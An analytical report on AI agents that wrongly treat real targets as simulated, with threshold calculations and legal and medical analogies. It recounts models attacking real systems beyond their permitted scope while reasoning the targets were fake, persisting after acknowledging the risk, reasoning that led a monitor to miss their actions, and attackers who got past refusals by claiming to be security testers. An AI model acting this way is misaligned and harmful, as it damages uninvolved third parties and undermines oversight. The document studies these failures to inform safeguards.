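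All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so that the attack could continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", which is close to what Anthropic means by biased reasoning. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and a model arguing for that conclusion had sound evidence to use. The stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

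To test whether the incident was a one-off, the team built 100 simulated security challenges in which a model had already failed several times to reach its assigned target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, the main explanation in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account, so it might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier.

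The study covers only security challenges, and it relies on the models' written reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify. The challenges were also simulated, so a model that called them simulated was right. The researchers still recommend treating harmful conduct in such tests as important evidence, because models sometimes call a real situation simulated. They note that OpenAI found signs of models thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the models were doing real work.

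### When the reasoning convinces the monitor

A model's mistaken view of its context can spread to the systems that supervise it. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 session through one of its monitors, a language model that checks records afterwards for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

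Removing the reasoning is not a general solution. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model eventually recognised the harm and wrote about it. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and have a person review the cases where the results disagree.

Anthropic also tried a filter that checks each action before it takes effect and can block it. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's session may have looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the filter was instructed to allow. If so, the filter and the model both relied on the label "exercise". A check on context is more useful when it uses information other than that label, such as a list of the addresses that belong to the exercise.

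### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July Anthropic attributed the first three incidents more to mistakes in setting up and running the tests than to misalignment, where a model itself does not behave as its developer intends. It argued that the prompts had told the models they had no internet access, that security exercises commonly include realistic details, and that the task was to attack something. The models had therefore, "arguably reasonably", taken real systems for simulated ones. The research model, the newest of the three, had also stopped on its own once it recognised a real company. Even then, Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5's efforts to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

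By September Anthropic had concluded that the models showed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The July account had relied largely on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Later experiments undermined two parts of the argument. Fresh copies of the models interpreted the same evidence differently, which makes the original models' mistake look less reasonable. The research model's decision to stop, which had made Anthropic somewhat optimistic about newer models, also turned out to be rare.

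Much still supports the July account. Anthropic continues to believe that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. The prompts contained a false statement, and an agent that distrusted every statement from its operator would be of little use. Many of Claude's training tasks also take place in simulations, so a model may have learned to assume it is in one when it is unsure. During training, that assumption was usually correct.

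A faulty network explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Mythos 5 kept going after writing that the attack would be wrong if the registry were real. In the UK incident, AISI had deliberately provided internet access, and the same model still described real people as simulated and attacked them. AISI's test had its own faults, so the evidence is imperfect, but it makes it hard to blame Mythos 5's conduct on one false sentence in Anthropic's prompts.

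The better explanation probably differs by model. For Mythos 5, the September account is much stronger. Opus 4.7 was reckless to assume permission that nobody had given, but it responded well to statements about authorisation, so a written scope might well have prevented the attack, as Anthropic suggested in July. The Opus 4.6 version might have done no harm if the abort command had worked. The research model falls between these cases because it made a real effort to find out where it was but then judged the results unfairly.

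The cause of the biased reasoning is still unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they had no access to the training details and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic, which did have access, found milder forms of the behaviour in about 2% to 4% of the training episodes it checked. The behaviour did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training did not steadily reward it. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it had left out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure, and it now thinks this was a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 worse.

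METR may be able to test these explanations. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to the records of all four incidents, to records from outside the period when they occurred, and to staff, who may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. AISI is also sharing its records with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings on either set of incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the closest thing it has published, and it is based only on Anthropic's August risk report. For now, the detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which made the Claude models, and AISI, which ran the UK test.

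## Setting the threshold for switching rules

When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, the model sometimes acknowledged a small chance that its targets were real, then continued anyway. Taking such a risk can be reasonable if a mistake would do little damage. A short calculation shows how small the chance has to be.

### The basic rule

Suppose an agent in a security exercise can either attack a target or stop. Let p be the chance that the target is real, H the harm of attacking a real target, and B the benefit of attacking a simulated one. Stopping counts as zero. Over many such decisions, attacking gains on average

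(1 − p) × B − p × H

which is more than zero only when

p < B / (B + H)

If B is 1 and H is 1,000, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the agent should attack only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the target is simulated. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the harm of a break-in against the benefit of a finished exercise. The limit depends only on the ratio of H to B. With B still at 1, the limit rises to about 1% if H is 100 and falls to about 0.01% if H is 10,000.

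Doctors have used the same reasoning since the 1970s to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) defines the therapeutic threshold as the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. A doctor treats when the probability of disease is above that threshold, whereas the agent acts when p is below its limit, because p is the probability of the harmful case.

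During the Mythos 5 session, Anthropic asked the model how likely it was that its target belonged to a real third party. The model answered 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 to 2% or less, but still planned to continue. If the benefit B is 1 and the harm H is 1,000, attacking loses 49 on average at 5% and 9 at 1%. Attacking makes sense at 5% only if the harm is less than 19 times the benefit, and at 1% only if it is less than 99 times. With these values, the chance would have to be below about 0.1%, so even 1% is about ten times too high to justify attacking.

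An agent should apply the limit to a whole plan when it commits to that plan. Otherwise, a series of harmless steps can lead to an attack whose harm it never assessed. Another of Mythos 5's arguments was that its next step, registering a throwaway account, was not itself the harmful act. That is true, and H is small for the account alone, but the model planned to use the account to publish a malicious package.

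The chance p also has to cover everyone who might be harmed without having agreed to it. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was a real company but put the chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise at 25%. At that probability, attacking makes sense only if the harm is less than three times the benefit. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, in 24% of the runs where the model did severe harm, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described anyone it encountered there as bots or actors.

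The formula assumes that the agent loses nothing by stopping. If the agent treats failure as a loss of S, it will attack whenever p is below (B + S) / (B + H). With S at 50, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 5%. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5 weighed failure this way, but another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that the loss from stopping matters. The researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task with a command, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns every time when they reran it from the point where it found its target gone, but within ten turns only 40% of the time when they reran it from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real.

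### When checking is worth the cost

An agent can often also check what the target is before deciding. Suppose the check always gives the right answer but lowers the agent's payoff by c. The agent then attacks only simulated targets and gains (1 − p) × B − c on average. In the table, B and H are the same as before, and c is 0.1.

| Chance that the target is real | Attack | Stop | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
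| 0.001% | 0.99 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5% | −49.05 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 95% | −949.95 | 0 | −0.05 |

Checking is better than attacking when p is above c/H, here 0.01%, and better than stopping when p is below 1 − c/B, here 90%, so it is the best choice between those two values. At 0.05%, for example, the basic rule would allow an attack, but checking first is better.

In practice, checks make mistakes. Suppose a check wrongly flags 10% of simulated targets as real and wrongly clears 1% of real ones. At a 5% chance that the target is real, checking still gains about 0.25. If the check instead clears 5% of real targets, checking loses about 1.7, and the agent should stop without checking. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the related point that a medical test is useful only if its result is likely to change what the doctor does.

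*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents deciding whether to ask the user a question. The agent estimates how good its best choice is now and how good its best choice would be, on average, after hearing the answer. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The researchers tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level. The researchers criticise this method because somebody has to retune the level whenever the task or the burden of asking changes. But a correct diagnosis in these tests was worth only ten times as much as a correct guess of an animal, so the results provide little evidence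 about decisions where a mistake does a thousand times as much harm as success does good.

The agent also has to know whether to ask a person or check for itself. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates uncertainty that only the user can resolve from uncertainty the agent can resolve by inspecting its environment. An agent can look up which database it is connected to, but it usually has to ask a person whether the owner agreed to an attack.

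Training can discourage a model from asking clarifying questions. The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released was trained without the tasks that reward accepting failure, and with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found it much more usable than a version without these changes, though Anthropic's account doesn't separate the effects of the two. A model that learns to avoid questions in general may also avoid the few that would prevent an attack on a stranger.

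Some checks are themselves harmful. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in artificial worlds where an observation sometimes has negative value because looking can remove an option. In security work, an agent that logs in to a server to find out whether the customer records on it are real has already broken in. It should start with checks that don't access the target, such as comparing the server's address with the written scope.

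### Small error rates over many runs

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a break-in is very unlikely in any single run, but ten million runs would produce about 425.

This rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. But models do sometimes falsely believe they are in a simulation during real work. OpenAI's figure of 0.76%, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, would mean that a model showed signs of this belief in 7,600 of every million sessions. If one in a thousand of those sessions led to a harmful act, there would be about eight such acts per million sessions.

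A developer can use these totals to test its choice of H. If agents make a million attacks, each with a 0.1% chance that the target is real, they will hit about 1,000 real targets. With H at 1,000 times B, the total harm roughly equals the total benefit. A developer who finds 1,000 break-ins unacceptable has set H too low. It could instead start from the number of break-ins it would tolerate. Tolerating one per million attacks means limiting the chance that a target is real to 0.0001%, which puts H at about a million times B. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistake, so one faulty update to a test network may cause many break-ins at once.

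### Weighing the evidence

The limit is useful only if the agent estimates p sensibly. The standard method is to start with the odds that the target is real, then multiply them by how many times more likely each new sign is on a real target than on a simulated one.

Suppose the instructions describe the target as simulated, so the agent starts with a one-in-a-million chance that it is real. The agent then sees a working payment page, which is, say, 100 times more likely on a real system. The chance rises to about one in 10,000, still below the 0.1% limit, so the agent attacks. If it had started at 1%, the same page would have raised the chance to about 50%. An agent that trusts a label too much at the start can therefore weigh strong evidence correctly and still make the wrong decision.

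The agent should base its starting figure on how often labels of that kind turn out to be false. If a testing company misconfigures one exercise in 200, the agent should start at 0.5% or higher, even when the company says the exercise is sealed. That is already above the limit, so the agent should check before its first attack.

A sign helps an agent tell reality from a simulation only if it is more likely in one than in the other. When Mythos 5 came across many real internet domains, it wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". In a few of its answers to Järviniemi and colleagues, it treated agreement on dates between independent sources as a mark of a good simulation. Disagreement would also have suggested a simulation, so nothing the model found could have counted as a sign of reality, and the test was worthless. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a lack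 of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation. A developer could require the agent to write down, before it runs a test, which result would mean "real" and what it will then do.

An agent can also become too certain by counting related signs separately. Besides the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant, Mythos 5 often cited two more signs that the maintainer was simulated: the maintainer's profile mentioned AI tools, and the maintainer approved their own changes within about a minute. A human programmer who works with an AI assistant would explain all three. Suppose an agent starts at even odds and takes each sign to be three times likelier if the maintainer is simulated. If it treats the signs as independent, it becomes 96% sure that the maintainer is simulated. If the signs all come from one underlying fact, it should be at most 75% sure. The same applies to signs that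 the context is real, because ten genuine security certificates seen through one connection may show little more than that the connection reaches the internet.

The agent's own search can also produce a misleading sign. In 21% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project matched the theme of the exercise. But it had found the project by searching for that theme, so it would have found a match whether or not the maintainer was real.

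### Probabilities or indicators

A developer could define the threshold as a list of observable facts instead of a probability, as courts do when they assess how intense a war is and how organised its parties are. For example, the agent would have to stop if it encountered an address outside the written scope or a stranger's login.

A list of in-scope addresses is much easier to audit than an agent's estimate, because a reviewer can check whether an address was on the list but has no way to tell whether the estimate should have been 0.05% or 0.5%. A list is also quicker to apply, which matters for an agent that takes thousands of actions and cannot deliberate at length about each. Constant and colleagues describe an economic view of law on which it is rational to follow a rule when deliberating would take more resources than following it.

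The Mythos 5 session shows how early an indicator can work. The model tried many email providers between about actions 85 and 300, then looked for a phone number and, briefly, for money to pay for one. It didn't publish its package until around action 1,400. A rule against opening accounts with outside services would have stopped it more than 1,000 actions earlier. However, picking the right indicator is easy after the event, and a list written beforehand would have missed some cases.

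Probability limits and lists of indicators can be gamed in different ways. An agent that wants to continue can lower its estimate that the target is real until it falls below the limit. When Anthropic asked the research model whether it would take its next step if it knew that the target was real, the model answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. An agent can argue about indicators too, but it has less room to argue when software compares the target's address with a list. Outsiders can manipulate indicators more easily, by arranging for a machine to show or hide whatever is on the list.

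The two methods work better together. The developer can use the formula in advance, with time to think and data from past runs, to list which facts should stop which actions. The agent then follows that list. It can also stop if it sees something worrying that the list doesn't cover, but it should never use a low estimate of p as a reason to ignore an indicator that is present.

### Separate limits for separate actions

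A single limit for a whole session would be too strict for harmless actions or too loose for dangerous ones. The table keeps B at 1 and gives example values of H.

| Action | Harm if the target is real | Highest acceptable chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public web page | 1 | 50% |
| Log in with a password found during the exercise | 100 | 1% |
| Delete a database that has a tested backup | 500 | 0.2% |
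| Delete a database that has no backup | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Publish a malicious package | 100,000 | 0.001% |

Doctors vary their thresholds in the same way. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. De Rooij and colleagues report a study that inferred thresholds from doctors' choices in hypothetical cases of tuberculosis in patients with HIV. The threshold for treatment was about an 80% probability of tuberculosis for a stable hospital patient but 3.4% for an unstable one, since waiting could be fatal.

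The table also shows the value of making an action reversible. A tested backup raises the limit for deleting a database from 0.01% to 0.2%, so an agent may gain more by making and testing one than by collecting more evidence about its context. But the backup has to survive the mistake, and the backups at PocketOS didn't.

An operator could try to loosen every limit by exaggerating B, for example by calling a test vital to national security. If B really were 1,000 times H, the formula would allow an attack on a target that was 99% likely to be real. The developer should therefore cap the limit for each dangerous action, whatever benefit anyone claims. A cap also reduces the damage from the formula's assumption that a tester's gain can cancel a stranger's loss.

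### Entering, leaving and expiry

An agent should need stronger evidence to start using permissive rules than to keep using them, because the decision to start affects every later action, while the decision to continue can be reconsidered before each one. A developer might let an agent switch to permissive rules only when p is below 0.01%, and make it switch back when p rises above 0.1%. The gap between the two thresholds also stops the agent from switching back and forth each time a minor clue changes its estimate.

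Leaving the permissive rules should also require a different kind of evidence from entering them. As with the stricter-only override, the agent's own observations should be enough for it to leave, but it should need permission from someone with authority over the target to enter or return. At action 81, Mythos 5 suspected that the package registry was real, but the suspicion lasted only one action. Under a one-way exit, that suspicion would have stopped the attack until a person confirmed the scope.

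In war, protections and wartime powers can both remain in force after the fighting ends. But an AI developer can end an agent's permissions as soon as there is serious doubt that they still apply, while keeping in force the agent's duties, such as preserving its records and reporting what it accessed or changed.

Permissive rules should also expire, because a correct classification can become wrong. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance each hour that somebody changes a test network so that it reaches real systems. Even if an agent starts out certain that the network is isolated, the chance that it is wrong will pass the 0.1% limit after about ten hours, and the limit for deleting a database without a backup after about one hour. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted from 10 to 34 hours.

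Some events should end an agent's permission at once. The research model's practice target shut down after 24 hours, and the model's permission to attack should have ended then. Other good times to check again which rules apply are when the agent reaches a new machine, gets a new login or has its record of the session replaced by a summary.

Rechecking which rules apply works best just before a dangerous action. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points near harmful actions, with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Since even the best-placed reminder failed 10% of the time, software should also block the action until the check is complete.

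### Unreliable probabilities and unpriced harms

One objection is that models are bad at estimating probabilities. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked the same models to review the results and estimate the chance that each attempt had succeeded. Gemini-3-Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but only 22% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 were overconfident too. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern, and suggests that an agent committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, adds that training by reward can make models' probability estimates worse.

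These studies are mostly about whether a task will succeed, so they are indirect evidence about context. The limits here are also so low that even a well-calibrated estimate would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that targets rated 0.1% likely to be real are in fact real no more often than that, a developer would need to check about 3,000 of them and find that none were real.

The estimates can still be useful for ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* found that confidence scores helped to separate better cases from worse ones, although nobody should read them as probabilities without correcting them against actual results. A developer could send the 10% of actions with the lowest confidence scores to a reviewer without trusting the scores themselves. The wording of the question also affects the estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers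 to look for bugs, the share of failed tasks that they rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new wording lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, and a statistical correction did better. A reviewer of an agent's context could similarly look for evidence that the target is real, preferably before the agent settles on a plan.

The objection that nobody can quantify the harms is harder to answer. Doctors have had the formula for decades and still don't agree with its results. De Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated thresholds for treating tuberculosis were around a 2% to 3% probability of disease, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. The calculated thresholds imply that treating a sick patient does 30 to 50 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. The doctors' thresholds imply a ratio between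 one and four. Doctors may give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they allow, and the calculation may leave out factors such as regret or pressure on a clinic. It is not clear which thresholds are better.

An AI developer faces at least as much disagreement, so it should not treat 0.1% as an established threshold. But it can often reach a decision without an exact value for H. Attacking a system that has a 5% chance of being real is justified only if breaking into a stranger's system is less than 19 times as bad as finishing the exercise is good. Few people would accept that, even if they disagreed about whether H should be 1,000 or 100,000. When reasonable values of H lead to different decisions, the developer can use the stricter value for irreversible actions.

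### Caution and capability tests

Very low limits cause the same problem for capability tests as the stricter-only override, because a cautious model will stop at a convincing target and the testers will learn only that it is cautious. Explicit permission from the machine's owner again removes much of the conflict. Testers can also reduce H by blocking every network address outside the exercise. A model that is wrong about its target can then do little damage, so a much higher chance of error is acceptable. With H at 0.1, the limit is about 91%. However, the isolation has to be real, and the agent needs some evidence of it beyond a sentence in its prompt to justify using the lower H.

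Internet access was standard in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber testing until the July incident, but Anthropic reports that it no longer is. Testing without it may understate what a model could do with live tools and information. Testers can partly make up for this by copying tools and documents into the sandbox beforehand, or by allowing connections to a short list of sites from which the model can download but not upload. They may have to accept a less certain answer about abilities that only a live connection would reveal.

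## Guarding against false claims about the context

Even a well-chosen threshold fails if people can meet it by lying. People have an incentive to lie about the context to get more permissive rules, and the incentive grows as the rules differ more between contexts. Lying is also easier because the person who wants the permissive rules often supplies the evidence that they apply.

When users lie about the context, they usually want help that the system would refuse them in ordinary use. Operators may want fewer refusals and interruptions, and developers and manufacturers may want to avoid duties that apply to products but not to research. States have claimed to be at war to gain wartime powers, and have denied it to avoid wartime duties.

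Some false claims are honest mistakes, as when Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access. Penalties may deter lies but do little to prevent such mistakes, so a developer needs defences against both.

### Claiming a war

Overclassification means calling a situation an armed conflict when it is not one. In *Counterterrorism and the risk of over-classification of situations of violence*, Gaggioli and Kilibarda (2021) argue that some states have treated terrorism as war since 2001 because the law of armed conflict has looser rules on killing and detention. They don't blame all of this on bad faith, because terrorist groups are often secretive and loosely structured, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a group is organised enough to be a party to a conflict. Some scholars want more flexible tests for this reason, and one of them argues that human rights law gives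 terrorists more room to act with impunity. Gaggioli and Kilibarda reply that flexibility does far more harm than good, since it lets states kill people whom the police would have had to arrest.

The United States has said since October 2025 that it is in a non-international armed conflict with drug cartels. The Coast Guard traditionally stopped suspected smuggling boats, seized the cargo and arrested the crew. In September 2025 the US military began destroying such boats, first in the Caribbean and later also in the eastern Pacific. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report from the American Society of International Law, describes notices to Congress in which the administration called the cartels "non-state armed groups" and the alleged smugglers "unlawful combatants".

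The government argues that the cartels' drugs have caused tens of thousands of American deaths, that the cartels' hostile acts together amount to an armed attack, and that the United States may respond in self-defence. Its delegate told the UN Security Council that the cartels were armed, well organised and had extensive paramilitary capabilities. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also argued that seizing boats had failed because cartels plan for the loss of some cargo. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*, Charles Dunlap, a former senior Air Force lawyer, argues that traffickers intend harm because they want to create addicts.

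The full legal reasoning is in a secret Justice Department memo. In *Killing Spree*, a 2026 report for the advocacy group WOLA, Isacson and Walsh pieced together the memo's main points from press accounts. The memo reportedly relies on a secret list of 24 groups and claims that they sell drugs to pay for violence, whereas criminal gangs usually use violence to protect their trade. It also reportedly treats the cocaine as the target, so the people on board count as enemy casualties or collateral damage.

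Critics apply the two Tadić conditions, intensity and organisation. They say the cartels have not fought US forces in any sustained way, and they cite an April 2025 US intelligence assessment that described Tren de Aragua, one of the listed groups, as decentralised and made up of loosely organised cells. Even in a real armed conflict, the military could target only members with a combat role and civilians directly taking part in the fighting. Pentagon officials reportedly told Congress that a link to a listed group could be enough to make someone a target, even at "three hops" from a known member. Just Security published an analysis concluding that the strikes have no legal basis under human rights law, and would have none under the law of armed conflict if it applied.

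According to the case report, lawyers outside the administration have overwhelmingly rejected the claim of armed conflict. Their argument is strongest on intensity, because the test measures fighting between the parties, and deaths from drug use are not fighting, no matter how many there are. Organisation is less clear, since some of the listed groups may have a real command structure.

The administration also told Congress that the strikes were not "hostilities". A US law of 1973 requires the president to get congressional approval within sixty days of sending forces into hostilities, so under this claim the deadline did not apply. Isacson and Walsh call the administration's two claims a contradiction. That is slightly too strong, because "armed conflict" and "hostilities" come from different laws, and the Obama administration made a similar argument about Libya in 2011. But a government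 can gain war powers and avoid oversight by changing how broadly it defines war. An AI company could do the same by calling a project a real security operation when it wants safety filters removed, and only research when a regulator asks for a risk assessment. A developer or regulator can prevent this by recording one description of the context and using it for every decision.

Outsiders also can't check how the military applies its classification. The Coast Guard still stops some boats and arrests their crews. When the Defense Department's inspector general asked how commanders choose between a lethal strike and an arrest, the military said it could not provide a description for public release.

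The strikes were continuing in late 2026. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports one on 30 November. By the next day, the campaign had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249 people* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). The memo was still secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups had sued for its release, which the government opposed on national security grounds. On 30 September, a federal judge rejected two of the government's other arguments and ordered it to hand over the memo for private review, according to *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (Klasfeld, 2026). *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo Secret* (ACLU, 2026) quotes the judge's finding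 that the Defense Department had treated the memo as its "effective law and policy". In late November, the ACLU was still asking the judge to reject the remaining arguments for secrecy. The lawsuit is about access to the memo, so an ACLU victory would not decide whether the armed conflict exists.

### Denying one

Underclassification is the opposite error, in which a government denies that a situation is an armed conflict when it is one. Gaggioli and Kilibarda give Russia's position on Chechnya as an example. Russia called its second war there, which began in 1999, a counter-terrorist operation, and treated it as law enforcement when victims brought cases to the European Court of Human Rights.

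One of those victims, Zara Isayeva, lost her son and three nieces in February 2000, when Russian aircraft dropped heavy bombs on the village of Katyr-Yurt after Chechen fighters had entered it. Russia had not declared martial law or a state of emergency, or formally suspended any of its human rights obligations, so in 2005 the court judged the attack by the ordinary rules. It found that Russia had violated the right to life, because dropping such bombs on a populated village was incompatible with the caution expected of a law-enforcement body.

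Denying the war let Russia avoid acknowledging its duties under the law of armed conflict, but it also meant Russia could not rely on the looser wartime rules on force in court. A false label is less attractive when whoever uses it has to accept every rule that comes with it. This works only if somebody can enforce those rules, and the court did not rule until five years after the bombing.

### Users who say they are testing

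Attackers have lied to AI systems about the context they are in. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Its members told the agent they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people involved only in a few important decisions.

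The false claim and the splitting of tasks supported each other. A request to scan a network is normal for a security firm, so each task was consistent with the claim. To detect the deception, a reviewer would have had to look at many tasks together or ask one of the thirty organisations whether it had hired anyone.

Google has reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. In a November 2025 threat report, it described a China-linked user who asked Gemini for help attacking a system and was refused. The user then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag exercise, got useful answers, and kept using the same excuse for other attacks. In February 2026, Google reported that another China-linked group had told Gemini to act as a security expert in an invented scenario, then asked it to plan tests against specific American targets. Companies can report only the cases they catch, so these reports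 can't show how often the excuse works.

#### When the request only looks hypothetical

A user may not need to claim anything about the context. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) gave three openly available models 150 harmful tasks, each in two versions, one naming a real organisation and the other an obviously made-up one. One task was to forge an academic transcript with perfect grades from either Stanford University or "Test University". The model could comply by filling in a request to a document-writing tool, and the researchers counted any non-empty request as compliance. One of the models, QwQ-32B, complied with 69.7% of the tasks when the organisation was made up and 36.2% when it was real.

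The researchers then checked whether a model's thoughts about being tested affected how often it complied. They used a separate set of prompts to find passages where a model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, and trained a simple program to recognise the internal activity that accompanied those passages. In a step called steering, they edited the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to strengthen or weaken that activity. The table shows how often each model complied.

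| Model | Version of the task | Unaltered | Steered towards thinking of a test | Steered away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Hypothetical | 69.7% | 85.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Hypothetical | 37.5% | 42.2% | 68.0% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Hypothetical | 20.8% | 40.2% | 15.4% |

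Steering towards thoughts of a test made all three models more compliant, though Qwen3 only slightly. Steering away from them made two models less compliant but roughly doubled Qwen3's compliance with real tasks. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that Qwen3's suspicion of a test had made it less compliant. A model that suspects a test may comply because it thinks no harm will follow, or refuse because it thinks someone is checking whether it refuses. Developers therefore can't assume that making a model less suspicious of tests will make it safer.

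Every model still complied more with hypothetical tasks after steering in either direction, so explicit thoughts about testing probably explain only part of the gap. Another part may be reasonable, because a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist deceives nobody, and a model that weighs harm should object to it less. But the user can replace "Test University" with a real name in a few seconds, so a model should judge such a document by what someone could do with it after that change.

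The study has limits. Its models date from 2025 and are small by current standards, each task was a single message, and a document would count as compliance even if it was stamped "fictional". Steering may also have changed more than the models' thoughts about tests, since the researchers found that several related ideas often occur together in their reasoning.

These results seem to conflict with those of Campbell and colleagues, who found that models refused defenders more often when they mentioned their authorisation. The studies used different models and tasks, but both findings could be true. Models may associate explicit claims of permission with lies about permission, whereas a fake-sounding name involves no such claim. If so, models were more cautious about an explicit claim than about a fake-sounding name, even though the claim is more honest and proves more.

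### Operators and developers who say it is only a test

An operator can exploit the same weakness by adding the word "test" to the standing instructions to reduce refusals. The operator may not think of this as lying, especially if the agent is new and the company regards its first month with customers as a trial, but the customers' records are real during that month.

Developers have a different reason to call something a test. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Without these exemptions, a university might have to meet product rules before running an experiment. The second exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and exempt work must still comply with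 other EU law, including laws against breaking into computers.

The incidents of 2026 led to a dispute over whether these exemptions cover agents that leave a test environment. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers think the research exemption exempts such testing from the Act. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. This gives the lawyers some support, because the definition seems to describe a planned trial and nobody planned for OpenAI's models to enter Hugging Face's systems.

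The other side can answer that an agent inside a stranger's live systems is no longer in a laboratory or a simulation, whatever its developer intended. If the exemption depended on intent, a developer that isolated its tests carelessly would face fewer duties than one that openly planned a real-world trial with safeguards. This view seems to fit the exemption's purpose better, although the definition's wording leaves room for doubt. The dispute doesn't arise once a model is on the market, because the testing exemption ends then.

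#### Defeat devices

In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software classified its context correctly, but Volkswagen deceptively presented the test results as evidence of how the cars behaved on the road.

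EU law already banned "defeat devices", which are parts or software that make emissions controls less effective in normal driving. It made an exception for devices needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and to keep the vehicle safe. Carmakers argued that reducing the controls prevented the engine from clogging and ageing. In December 2020, in a French case about an unnamed carmaker, the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument. It held that the exception covers only immediate risks of damage that make the car dangerous to drive. Otherwise almost any device could qualify, because nearly every engine lasts longer if it works less hard.

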